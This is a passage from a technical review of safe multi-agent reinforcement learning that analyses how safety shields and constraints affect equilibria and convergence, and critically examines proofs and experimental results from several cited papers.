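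The example also shows why the proof for Markov potential games doesn't extend to centralized shields. Suppose both agents independently propose A half the time, and the shield executes AB whenever they propose AA. The environment then receives AB half the time, and BA and BB a quarter of the time each. Agent 1 executes A in half of all rounds and agent 2 in a quarter. If they acted independently at these rates, both would execute A in one round out of eight, but the shield never executes AA. The shield therefore correlates the executed actions, whereas the definition of a Markov potential game only compares policies that agents follow independently.

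### How a shield can stop a cycle

A shield can also make learning converge in a game where it would otherwise cycle. In matching pennies, suppose showing two heads is unsafe, so the shield turns the second player's coin to tails when both players propose heads. The first player, who would have won with two heads, now loses in that case and can win only if both players propose tails.

The second player can now win every round by always proposing heads, so it moves towards heads, while the first player moves towards tails to improve its chance of a match. Neither player ever reverses direction, so play can't circle. If both start from an even mix and take steps of 0.05, the second player always proposes heads after eight steps. By then the first player proposes heads about 26 percent of the time, and it stops changing because it loses whatever it proposes.

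The shielded game is still zero-sum, but its value to the first player has dropped from 0 to −1. The payoffs would have been the same if the shield had turned the first player's coin instead. The policies converge in either case because the shield guarantees that the second player wins. An experimenter who compared learning with and without this shield might conclude that shielding helps convergence, without noticing that the shield had determined the winner.

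### Giving one agent the right of way

The joint actions a decentralized shield allows are the product of the agents' individual sets of permitted actions, so every combination of permitted actions must be safe. In the invented game, only AB, BA and BB are safe. Allowing both AB and BA would also allow AA, so a decentralized shield has to block AB or BA.

Melcer and colleagues' algorithm starts from an arbitrary safe joint action and adds permissions one at a time. Suppose it starts from BB and processes agent 1 first. It permits A for agent 1 because AB is safe, then rejects A for agent 2 because that would allow AA, which is unsafe. Agent 2 must play B, and agent 1 prefers B to A, so the agents settle on BB with payoffs of 2 and 0.

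If the algorithm considers agent 2 first, agent 1 must play B and agent 2 is free to choose. Agent 2 prefers A, so the agents settle on BA with payoffs of 0 and 1. The result therefore depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the agents before training begins. Melcer and colleagues call this priority "right of way" and acknowledge that the algorithm's arbitrary choices don't affect safety but could affect performance.

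In return, learning is easier to analyse. Removing actions from a potential game leaves a potential game, because the original potential function still tracks how each remaining switch of action changes the payoff of the agent making it. The proof for separate filters also covers a decentralized post-posed shield if each agent's substitute action depends only on the state and that agent's own proposal. With such a shield, a Markov potential game remains one, at least without punishments. The shields that Melcer and colleagues built for their grid worlds need no memory of earlier states, because the agents' current relative position determines the shield's internal state.

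An equilibrium of the restricted game need not be an equilibrium of the original one. When agent 1 has the right of way, agent 2 earns 0 at BB. Agent 2 could earn 1 by switching to A, which would be safe as long as agent 1 keeps playing B. The shield blocks the switch only because agent 1 might play A.

### When safe actions depend on the others

Agent 2's position at BB suggests defining an equilibrium differently, by letting each agent's allowed actions depend on what the others do instead of fixing them in advance. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, the agents' strategies are jointly safe, and no agent can gain by switching alone to another strategy that is safe given the others' strategies.

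In the invented game, BA is the only such equilibrium. At AB, agent 1 can safely get more reward by switching to B, and at BB, agent 2 can safely get more by switching to A. At BA, agent 1 can't safely switch to A, and agent 2 would get less by switching to B.

The definition can also add equilibria that the unrestricted game doesn't have. Suppose two robots each earn 1 for going to the same charging point, but they collide if both go. If the rewards don't penalize collisions, the only ordinary equilibrium is for both to go. There are two generalized equilibria in which one robot charges and the other stays away. The robot that stays away would earn more by charging, but it can't do so safely while the other is there.

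A post-posed shield lets agents propose unsafe actions and then changes what is executed, whereas a generalized equilibrium treats unsafe deviations as unavailable. When the shield executes AB in place of AA, agent 1 deviates from BA by proposing an unsafe action, so BA is not an equilibrium of the shielded game even though it is the generalized equilibrium.

Proofs that a generalized equilibrium exists need extra conditions. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) traces these conditions to Debreu, who assumed in 1952 that every agent has an allowed strategy whatever the others do. This assumption is often unrealistic for safety rules, because one agent's violation can leave another with no safe response. In 1965, Rosen dropped it for agents that share the same constraints, but required the set of jointly allowed strategies to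 be convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed joint strategies is also allowed.

Jordan and Kamgarpour need neither assumption, but they require each agent's payoff and each shared constraint to be concave in that agent's own strategy. This always holds for expected payoffs and expected costs in a one-state game, because they are linear in an agent's own probabilities. Also, whenever the agents are at the limit of some constraints, each agent must be able to bring them strictly within all of those limits by slightly changing its own strategy.

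A safety rule that allows no risk fails the second condition. In the invented game, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the agents choose A. If they choose independently, AA has probability $pq$, so a rule that forbids AA requires $pq=0$. At BB, both probabilities are already zero, so neither agent can reduce $pq$. The theorem would apply if the rule allowed a small risk, such as $pq\le 0.01$. BA is an equilibrium here anyway, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists under rules that allow no risk.

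For potential games, Jordan and Kamgarpour also prove that a learning method converges. Each agent adds to its payoff a barrier term that falls without limit as the agents approach the constraint. The term is the same for every agent, so the game keeps a potential, as it does with equal penalties. If the agents start strictly inside the constraint, they come within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a similar method without constraints. A rule that allows no risk, like the one in the invented game, may leave no such starting point. The method also isn't algorithm-agnostic, because each agent needs the constraint's current value and slope.

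In Markov games, researchers usually limit the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour instead of forbidding individual actions. Alatur and colleagues show that if such a game has a potential, the joint policy with the highest potential among the allowed ones is a generalized equilibrium. Any allowed deviation that benefited an agent would raise the potential by the same amount, which is impossible at the maximum. In the invented game, BA is a generalized equilibrium for the same reason, since it has the highest potential of the three safe joint actions.

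These results depend on shared constraints. If the agents face different constraints, a generalized equilibrium may not exist, as Jordan and Kamgarpour show with an example. They also point out that even two-player zero-sum games, which are normally easy to solve, become computationally intractable if the players' constraints differ. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) assumes a single cost function for all agents and leaves different costs to future work.

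### Shields that change during training

Some shields seem to change constantly but follow a fixed rule. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a shield that monitors the states the agent could reach in the next few steps. Shields merge when agents come close to each other and split again when the agents move apart. The method also recomputes a shield when it expires or when an agent tries to leave the area it covers.

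If the rules for merging, splitting and recomputing are fixed, this is a fixed shield with memory, whose internal state records which shields exist and when they expire. Agents that observe this state face a single Markov game. However, Xiao and colleagues compute the shields from a neural network's predictions of the environment. While this network is still learning, the same situation can lead to different corrections at different times, so the game changes. Their method trains the network at the beginning, which limits this problem if the network then stays fixed.

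In another design, the shield's memory makes it depend on the agents' own learning. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes shields that steer agents towards a chosen equilibrium of Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. With the payoffs used, one equilibrium has each hunter choosing the stag 60 percent of the time. To reach it, a shield stores the agents' most recent actions and adjusts their policies more strongly the further these actions are from the 60–40 mix.

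If the agents observe the stored actions, they face one fixed game with many more states. Storing the last ten rounds for two hunters gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible records. If the agents don't observe the stored actions, the shield's response to the same proposal shifts as their behaviour changes, as it did in the tank example when the learner couldn't see how long the valve had been open.

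A shield whose rule actually changes can prevent convergence even if every version gives a potential game. Suppose an engineer alternates the right of way in the invented game every 1,000 steps. Learning leads to BB when agent 1 has the right of way and to BA when agent 2 has it, so the executed actions alternate between BB and BA forever. Each version has a potential that rises as the agents learn, but a policy change that raises one potential can lower the other, so the argument that rules out cycles fails.

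If the shield stops changing, a theorem that allows any starting point applies from then on. For independent policy gradient in a potential game, updates are counted from the last change. Theorems that require agents to start near an equilibrium may still not apply, because a late change can move the equilibrium away from the agents' current policies.

The shield doesn't always have to stop changing. In a zero-sum game, minimax-Q estimates values that depend on the shield but not on how the opponent currently plays. So with exact updates, the earlier bound $e_{k+1}\le\gamma e_k+d$ applies, where $d$ is now the most that a shield change can move these values between updates. If the shield's changes shrink to zero, so does the error. For independent learners in general games, a shield that settles removes only one source of change, because the other agents are still learning.

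## What has been proved about particular methods for safe multi-agent learning?

For most methods, researchers have proved safety but not convergence. The existing convergence proofs cover methods that have a single learner, train the agents in turn, or build the safety limit into the learning algorithm. Methods of this last kind are not algorithm-agnostic.

### Shields that make unsafe actions rarer

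Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study soft shields, which make risky actions less likely instead of blocking them. Each agent has its own shield, a short logic program that estimates the probability $w_a$ that action $a$ is safe in the current state. If the agent's policy chooses $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, the shield changes this to

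$$\pi^+_a=\frac{w_a\,\pi_a}{\sum_b w_b\,\pi_b}.$$

Suppose two actions are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and without the shield the agent chooses each half the time, so it acts safely 70 percent of the time. The shield raises the probability of choosing the safer action to 0.64, so the agent acts safely about 76 percent of the time.

The safety theorem states that in every state, each agent's shielded policy is at least as safe as its original one. With the shield, the probability of acting safely is $\sum_a w_a^2\pi_a/\sum_a w_a\pi_a$. This can't be lower than the original $\sum_a w_a\pi_a$, because an average of squares is never below the square of the average. Chatterji and Acar also claim that the shielded policies are strictly safer whenever an original policy violates its shield. This holds only if the actions the agent uses differ in safety. If they are all safe with probability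 0.8, for example, the shield leaves the policy unchanged.

This guarantee is much weaker than a hard shield's, which blocks every unsafe action. The agent in the example still acts unsafely about a quarter of the time. The theorem also compares each agent only with its own shield, so it doesn't rule out a collision between two actions that the separate shields both rate as safe.

### A convergence proof for one learner

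Chatterji and Acar adapt Q-learning to these shields by adding a safety penalty to the error that the learner minimizes:

$$\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2-c\,\log P(\text{safe}\mid s),$$

where $P(\text{safe}\mid s)$ is the probability that the shielded policy acts safely and $c\ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. They claim that this method converges to an optimal safe policy if the shield has perfect safety information.

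The proof in the appendix first shows that with perfect information, every $w_a$ is either 0 or 1. Unsafe actions then get probability zero, so the soft shield becomes a hard one. The shielded policy is certain to be safe, so the penalty is $\log 1=0$. This leaves ordinary Q-learning restricted to safe actions. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem then applies under its usual conditions, except that the learner has to keep trying every safe action rather than every action.

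The proof therefore concerns a single learner in one fixed MDP. Chatterji and Acar present the method as a way to shield independent Q-learners, but the proof applies to any one of these learners only if the others have stopped learning.

Chatterji and Acar extend the result from tables to linear function approximation in a remark that cites earlier work on temporal-difference learning. That work is about estimating the value of a fixed policy, so it doesn't show that a learner will converge while it keeps improving its policy. They acknowledge that global convergence is unsolved for neural networks. Their multi-agent experiments all use proximal policy optimization or deep Q-networks, so the theorem doesn't cover any of them.

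### Steering agents towards an equilibrium

One experiment uses Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag. The equilibria and returns that Chatterji and Acar report imply the following payoffs, with the row hunter's first.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5, 5 | −1, 3 |
| Hare | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |

If the other hunter chooses the stag with probability $q$, choosing the stag earns $5q-3$ more than choosing the hare. The stag is therefore better only if $q$ exceeds 0.6, and agents that start from an even mix learn to hunt hares. The researchers ran each version with five random seeds.

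| Shield | Average return per round | Share of stag choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 ± 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Forbids hare | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Aims at the 60–40 mixed equilibrium | 2.57 ± 0.48 | 0.58 |

The unshielded agents settled too, on the equilibrium where both hunt hares. This game has a potential, so small gradient steps can't cycle in it even without a shield. The shield changed equilibrium selection, meaning which outcome the agents settled on.

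A shield that forbids hunting hares leaves each agent only one action, so any learning algorithm converges immediately. Chatterji and Acar prove that such a shield exists for every game. But such a shield can also force a bad outcome. If one hunter could choose only the stag and the other only the hare, they would always earn −1 and 3, even though the first hunter would prefer to switch.

The mixed equilibrium is harder to maintain because it is unstable. If one hunter chooses the stag 61 percent of the time instead of the target 60, the other does best by always choosing it, so the shield has to keep moving the agents back toward the equilibrium. The published formula can't do this because it treats the absolute difference between an action's recent frequency and its target as the probability that the action is unsafe. If an agent has recently chosen the stag 80 percent of the time, the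 stag is 20 points above its target and the hare 20 points below, so both actions are safe with probability 0.8 and the policy stays the same. The shielded agents did behave differently from the unshielded ones, so the code may use a different rule, or something else in training may explain the result.

In a grid version of Stag Hunt, two unshielded agents earned a return of about 14 per episode. They earned 68 with a weak shield, which acts only when an agent is next to the stag, and 387 with a strong one. The strong shield treats behavior as unsafe unless the agents approach the stag, wait for their partner and then attack. Those rules are most of a winning strategy, so the higher return is weak evidence that shielding helps agents learn.

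Shields can also influence unshielded agents. In another game, five agents chose whether to pay into a common pot, which the game multiplied and divided equally. Some agents had shields that made them always pay. When all the agents shared their neural networks, the unshielded ones paid more often, even when the average multiplier was 0.5 and paying lost them money. They had learned from the shielded agents' experience through the shared weights, so they were not simply choosing their own best replies.

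### Training agents one after another

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) avoid non-stationarity by training agents in sequence. In their main example, nine controlled cars follow a lead car that changes speed at random. Each controlled car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which it must keep between 0 and 200 metres.

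Most of the cars can't guarantee a safe gap to the car ahead on their own. If one is hit from behind, both cars in the collision come to a halt, and the one in front can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this by letting each shield rely on guarantees that other shields provide. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe gap without any assumptions. The next car's shield can then assume that the last car won't hit it, and so on up the line. The argument isn't circular, because each shield relies only on guarantees already established.

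Brorholt and colleagues prove that the local shields together keep the whole system safe if they always leave the agents at least one joint action. The agents don't need to communicate while driving, but an engineer has to write the local guarantees by hand.

The shields also make it possible to train the cars one at a time. Without shields, how a car should drive would depend on the car ahead and also on the car behind, because that car might cause a crash. The shields prevent this, so how a car should drive depends only on the car ahead. The algorithm first trains the car directly behind the leader and freezes its policy, then trains the next car, and so on to the last.

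Each learner faces a fixed environment, because the agents that affect it have finished learning and the others can't affect it. A single pass is therefore enough. When agents influence each other in both directions, training in turns can go on forever, as in matching pennies. If the dependencies form a cycle, the algorithm stops with an error.

The learning theorem states that each agent sees the same distribution of observations during training as it will when all the finished policies run together, but it doesn't prove that training converges. A car also doesn't see everything the driver ahead reacts to, so its observations generally aren't the states of an MDP, and the Q-learning theorem doesn't automatically apply.

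Brorholt and colleagues also prove that the final policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can lower one agent's cost without raising another's. The theorem assumes that each agent's training has converged to its best policy and that this policy is unique. Any change to the first agent's policy must then raise its cost. With that policy fixed, any change to the second agent's policy must raise the second agent's cost, and so on. Uniqueness matters because a car might have two equally good ways to drive, and training might find the one that is worse for the car behind.

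Under the same assumptions, the policies are also a Nash equilibrium of the shielded game, since each agent's policy is a best response to the policies of the agents that affect it. The total cost can still be higher than necessary, because each agent minimizes only its own cost, even when accepting a slightly higher one would greatly reduce the others' costs.

In the car example, computing a centralized shield for only two controlled cars was less than 3 percent complete after 12 hours. Computing a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use copies of it. Training aimed to minimize the sum of the gaps between cars over 100 one-second steps. The best sequentially trained policies reduced this sum to 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres, compared with 80 metres for random driving with the same shields.

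The best policy from MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization, reduced the average gap to 19 metres, but it had no shield, and its cars drove close enough to risk crashing. MAPPO's results also varied widely across ten repetitions, whereas sequential training produced similar policies each time.

The second case study was a chemical plant with ten production units, which could take material from each other or buy it from outside. No tank was allowed to overflow, and the two units supplying the consumers were never allowed to run empty. The shields guaranteed that upstream units wouldn't run out, so training could start with the units nearest the consumers and work backwards. The lowest cost was 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy controlling all the units and 291 for unshielded MAPPO.

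### Limiting expected harm

Other researchers build a safety limit into the learning algorithm. In a constrained Markov potential game, the agents must keep the expected total of an unwanted quantity, such as collisions, below a limit. This is weaker than the safety a hard shield provides. For example, Alatur and colleagues had two agents cross a 4×4 grid with a limit of 0.1 expected collisions per episode. Under the final policies, the agents collided in one episode out of ten, exactly at the limit.

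An obvious method is to subtract a penalty from the agents' reward for each unit of cost and adjust the penalty until they respect the limit. With a single agent, some penalty gives the best return the limit allows. This is called strong duality. Alatur and colleagues use a small team game to show that strong duality can fail with several agents. The table gives the reward that both agents receive.

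| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 4 |

The probability that both agents choose action 2 may not exceed 1/2. The best allowed policy is for each agent to choose action 2 independently about 71 percent of the time, which earns 3.09. But penalizing the team whenever both choose action 2 cannot produce this policy, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is below 1, the team does best when both agents always choose action 2, which breaks the limit. If it is above 1, they do best by always choosing action 1, which earns only 3. If it is exactly 1, these two policies are equally good, and both are better than any policy in which the agents randomize independently.

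A central controller could toss a coin and tell both agents to choose action 1 or both to choose action 2, which would earn 3.5 on average and meet the limit exactly. Agents that choose independently can't coordinate this way, so they would sometimes choose different actions.

Alatur and colleagues therefore have the agents take turns. The agents start with policies that respect the limit. In each round, every agent works out its best allowed policy while the others' policies stay fixed, and the agent with the largest improvement switches. Each switch raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$, but with $n$ agents, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $nH$. After at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ switches, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another allowed policy. For two agents, six steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound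 is 240 switches.

This proof assumes that the agents know the rules of the game and can solve their own constrained problems. It also holds for a cost limit of zero, in which case the agents never incur any cost. For example, in the invented game where AA is unsafe and the shield's choice of substitute determines whether learning cycles, agents that start at BB and take turns stop at BA after agent 2 switches to A.

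If the agents don't know the transition rule, the proof assumes that each agent can bring the expected cost strictly below the limit, whatever the others do. That excludes a limit of zero. The number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the agents can query a simulator in any state, and as $1/\varepsilon^5$ if they have to learn by acting and stay within the limit throughout.

Jordan and colleagues prove convergence for agents that all update at the same time. At each step, every agent estimates the shared cost from its own experience. If the estimate is within the limit, the agent takes a gradient step to improve its reward; otherwise, it takes one to reduce the cost. An added term keeps the policies close to where the current round of updates began.

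With exact gradients, some policy reached during training is within $\varepsilon$ of a constrained Nash equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. With gradients estimated from samples, the result holds in expectation, and the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^7$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 128 times as many samples. The agents must start strictly within the limit, which again excludes a limit of zero, and must be able to keep some slack as they learn. They must also share a cost function, run the same algorithm and pick the same randomly chosen step at the end of each round. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that running the same algorithm may count as implicit coordination.

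### Small steps in sequence

Gu and colleagues proposed MACPO, a deep learning method, in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021). Agents in a team update their policies one after another, and each takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made. A limit on how far a policy may move in one update keeps the estimates of reward and cost reasonably accurate. If no update within that limit satisfies the safety constraint, the agent takes a step that reduces the cost.

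In theory, no round of updates lowers the team's expected reward or breaks the limits on expected cost. Since the reward is bounded, it must eventually level off. But this alone doesn't show that the policies settle or reach an equilibrium.

The practical version doesn't keep the full guarantee. As *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out, this version relies on sampled data, local approximations and a limited search for each update, so it can't guarantee that every run respects the constraints. The 2021 paper also introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight of a safety penalty during training. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it doesn't guarantee that hard safety constraints are met either.

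### Learning together behind a hard shield

A single search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no theorem specifically about several agents learning together behind a hard shield, but it could have missed one. For now, convergence guarantees for such agents have to come from applying general results, such as the one for V-learning, to the shielded game.

*RECREG* (2026) includes a convergence lemma for a single Q-learner behind a shield whose classification of actions as safe or unsafe changes during training. Under conditions that include the usual ones on step sizes and exploration, the learner's value estimates converge to the optimal values for the correct classification. The lemma assumes that the underlying MDP stays fixed, so it doesn't cover changes caused by other learners.

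The closest multi-agent work is by Adalat and colleagues, who give each agent a local promise. In their two-agent example, where only (1,1) is unsafe, agent 2 can promise always to choose 0. Agent 1 may then safely choose 1, so the team can reach its best outcome, (1,0). Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together, so they can allow agents to rely on each other's promises in a circle, which Brorholt and colleagues do not.

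During training, a separate learning algorithm chooses among sets of promises that have passed this check. Adalat and colleagues prove that the agents stay safe and that the best safe deterministic policy remains available if the collection of promises can represent it. Neither result shows that the agents will learn that policy. When the algorithm selects a different set of promises, it changes which actions the agents may take, and therefore the game they are learning to play.

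## What have experiments with shielded agents found?

In most published experiments, agents trained behind a shield reached a steady level of reward, and shields built from a correct model prevented every collision. The final reward was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than without a shield. Serious problems arose in two studies, one in which the shield changed during training and another in which agents lost reward for getting close to obstacles and to each other.

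### Two agents on four grid maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their shields on four grid maps, named ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. On each map, two agents had to reach different targets without colliding. An agent lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, and earned 100 for reaching its target. The agents used CQ-learning, a form of Q-learning in which an agent ignores the others except where it has detected conflicts.

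The agents trained for 1,000 episodes while the exploration rate fell linearly. The researchers then ran ten evaluation episodes with 5 percent exploration and averaged the results over ten independent runs. Each cell of the table gives the number of steps the agents needed, followed by their reward.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | Independent Q-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, centralized shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
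|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 30.35 / −10.20 | 8.66 / 89.53 | 7.03 / 93.85 | 7.31 / 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 46.58 / −19.17 | 10.96 / 88.96 | 12.08 / 88.44 | 13.20 / 84.88 |
| MIT | 18 | 20.84 / 77.33 | 42.93 / 30.38 | 28.38 / 73.94 | 29.96 / 37.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 34.80 / −160.18 | 13.97 / 84.78 | 11.97 / 88.44 | 14.02 / 83.77 |

The shielded agents never collided, while agents using CQ-learning without a shield collided on every map. The centralized shield raised CQ-learning's reward on three of the four maps and lowered it slightly on Pentagon. Factored shields raised it on two maps and lowered it on the other two. The researchers describe the policies learned with the two kinds of shield as similar in quality, but on MIT the agents with factored shields earned about half as much reward as those with the centralized shield.

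Shielded agents still fell short of the best possible policies. With the centralized shield, they took 28.38 steps on the MIT map, where 18 are enough, and 7.03 on ISR, where 5 are enough. Random exploration can't explain the whole gap on MIT, because independent Q-learners with the same exploration rate and no shield took only 20.84 steps there, without collisions. On this map, changing the learning algorithm helped more than adding a shield, although independent Q-learning did far worse on the other three maps.

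The researchers also tried to prevent collisions by raising the penalty instead of using a shield. Independent Q-learners kept colliding on some maps, and on the MIT and SUNY maps they stopped trying to reach their targets. CQ-learning agents collided less often, but a higher penalty didn't guarantee zero collisions for them either.

### Other shields on the same maps

Melcer and colleagues used the same maps in 2022 to test decentralized shields, but their two agents had almost identical rewards. Both earned 100 only when both had reached their goals, and without a shield both lost 30 for a collision. The agents learned independently with Q-tables for 2.5 million steps. The researchers trained ten pairs for each combination of map, starting positions (fixed or random) and type of shield. When a shield corrected an agent's action, the agent updated its estimates for both the executed action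 and the proposed one, with a penalty of 10 for the proposed one.

Agents with either type of shield never collided, and their rewards were usually close to those of unshielded agents. On ISR with fixed starting positions, for example, agents earned 90.4 with a centralized shield, 89.9 with decentralized shields and 90.0 without a shield. The unshielded agents averaged 12.3 collisions per 100 test episodes there, but none on MIT or SUNY.

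Agents with decentralized shields did worse in a few cases. On Pentagon with fixed starts, they earned 82.0, while agents earned 89.0 with the centralized shield and 89.7 without a shield. The standard error of 5.8 over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 18 between runs, so a few runs probably ended far below the rest. On ISR with random starts, agents with decentralized shields earned 7.5 less than unshielded ones, a gap of about three standard errors. The researchers concluded that performance was comparable overall, which fits most of their results but not these.

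Xiao and colleagues tested their dynamic shields, which merge and split as agents move, in five runs with four agents on grid maps from the same benchmark. Agents using CQ-learning needed fewer steps with dynamic shields than with factored ones, because they spent less time waiting at the borders between shields. With dynamic shields, they eventually needed about as many steps as unshielded agents.

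This comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers report the highest reward during training and the fewest steps to the targets, which show the agents' best performance but not whether they sustained it. The unshielded agents are also a poor standard. In the tests by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, two unshielded CQ-learning agents took 42.93 steps on the MIT map, more than twice the minimum. Yet *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), a two-page account of the grid experiments, treats the unshielded agents' number of steps as the "ground truth".

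### More agents and continuous movement

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also trained four agents with MADDPG on two open-space navigation tasks, cross and antipodal. The agents earned more reward the closer they were to their targets and lost 1 point for each collision. Over 20,000 training episodes, runs with factored shields had no collisions, while the average run without shields had 207 on the cross task and 14,419 on the antipodal task, or about seven for every ten episodes.

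Rewards on the cross task were similar with and without shields. On the antipodal task, unshielded agents earned more despite their many collisions. This result conflicts with the researchers' summary that shields kept agents safe without reducing the quality of their policies. It doesn't show that the shields harmed learning, though, because safe behaviour may earn less when the penalty for a collision is only 1 point.

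In a second experiment, Melcer and colleagues gave two agents momentum, so that they had to brake well before a collision. The agents used deep Q-networks. When they could see each other's relative position and velocity, returns with fixed starts were 91.6 with either type of shield and 90.7 without one, averaged over ten runs. When they couldn't see velocities, shields helped more:

| Starting positions | Centralized shield | Decentralized shields | No shield |
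|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70.9 | 82.8 | 67.8 |
| Random | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 |

These are averages over 50 runs. With random starts, the unshielded agents broke the safety rule about 116 times in 100 test episodes.

The decentralized shields beat the centralized one, which is surprising because the centralized shield allows more joint actions. This may be because a centralized shield's corrections also depend on the other agent's proposals, which makes the effects of the corrections harder to learn. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

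Xiao and colleagues trained up to 12 agents on two tasks in a continuous environment. In the first task, all agents cooperate to reach targets without colliding. The second, called simple adversary, has three agents for every adversary, and the agents try to reach a target while misleading the adversary about the target's location. They used MADDPG and its single-agent counterpart, DDPG, as the learning algorithms.

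Dynamic shields prevented all collisions. On the cooperative task with 12 agents, MADDPG earned a reward of −129 with dynamic shields. With a penalty for collisions in place of the shields, it earned −141 and the agents still collided 38 times. A filter based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast an agent may approach danger, also prevented all collisions and earned −138. With four agents, the barrier filter earned −75 and dynamic shields earned −77. The differences between the barrier filter and dynamic shields are no larger than the reported spread between test runs.

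The results above assume that the shield's designer knows how the environment works. In another test, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the agents' movements and built the shields from its predictions. With eight agents, these shields no longer prevented every collision, but more than 90 percent of steps were free of collisions.

### What the convergence claims rest on

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues base their claim of convergence on learning curves, which cover 1,000 episodes for the grid maps and 20,000 for the navigation tasks. The curves show the average reward over ten runs and its standard deviation.

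Melcer and colleagues write that 2.5 million steps were "sufficient for convergence in all variations" of the grid experiment. In their training curves, no type of shield made learning much faster or slower. Xiao and colleagues conclude from their curves that agents with dynamic shields converged faster and at higher rewards, but most of the comparison agents had a collision penalty instead of a shield. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how fast the same agents would have learned with neither a shield nor an added penalty.

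In all three studies, convergence means that the reward levelled off. The researchers didn't test whether the policies had stopped changing or whether they formed an equilibrium.

### When a filter slows or destabilizes learning

A shield can slow learning simply because the safe task is harder. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a single agent using proximal policy optimization learned slightly more slowly with a shield in most tests, and much more slowly in the two Bridge Crossing environments. Without a shield, the best route there was straight ahead, and the agent found it immediately. The shielded agent had to find a bridge or a way around lava.

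A shield that changes during training can cause a more serious problem. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) describes shields that start without a model or a safety specification and learn from the agents' violations. Each agent has a neural network that scores its actions from 0 to 1, and the shield permits actions that score above 0.5. The networks learn together to predict whether a joint action is safe. Their joint prediction can't fall below the lowest individual score, so they can predict that a joint action is unsafe only by giving at least one agent's part of it a low score. Each agent's best action always scores 1, so the shield never blocks all of an agent's actions.

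The agents learned at the same time using MAPPO, which kept raising the probability of a favoured action until it was sometimes $10^{200}$ times as likely as the next best. If the shield then learned that this action was unsafe, the agent had to choose one with almost zero probability under its policy. The resulting update was so large that it caused "catastrophic gradient magnitudes and floating point errors".

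Melcer and colleagues solved this by changing the learning algorithm. They stopped updates that would push two actions' logits more than 20 apart, which keeps one action from becoming much more than 485 million times as likely as another. They also pulled the logits of blocked actions towards the logit of the least likely permitted action. A shield that needs these changes is no longer agnostic to the algorithm, although they suspect Q-learning wouldn't need these changes.

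With these changes, violations fell to zero on the ISR map and in two versions of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a small kitchen. Each test had ten runs. On ISR, where a collision ended the episode and every step slightly reduced the reward, unshielded agents learned to collide immediately. The shield prevented this, and shielded agents earned more reward. In Overcooked, shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded agents, while agents given a large penalty for collisions failed to learn a useful policy.

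Barrier filters can create difficulties even when they don't change. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots behind a centralized barrier filter. For each pair of robots, the filter tracks $h$, the distance between them minus a minimum distance, and requires

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h.$$

The simpler of two robot models uses $\alpha=3$, so two robots whose separation is 0.5 metres above the minimum may approach each other at no more than 1.5 metres per second. If their proposed actions would exceed this limit, the filter replaces them with the closest joint action that satisfies all the constraints.

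The researchers wanted robots that would stay safe after the filter was removed. In the hardest setting, three robots with momentum had to cross an area with four obstacles, using only local sensing. Without the filter, robots that had trained behind it with soft actor-critic reached all their goals but collided in 98 percent of episodes. Because of action aliasing (different proposals leading to the same executed action), the critic had overestimated the value of dangerous proposals. The training data also contained few near-collisions. Carr and colleagues' single agents had also depended on their shield.

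CBF-RL, an existing method, uses the same filter but also subtracts reward when a robot violates the barrier condition or the filter intervenes. In the hardest setting, this reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 98 to 44 percent, but the robots reached only 11 percent of their goals instead of all of them. They reached almost none even with the filter still in place. A single robot trained with CBF-RL reached at least 97 percent of its goals, so the problem arose in crowded settings, where every route passes close to something and robots can avoid the penalties only by staying away from their goals.

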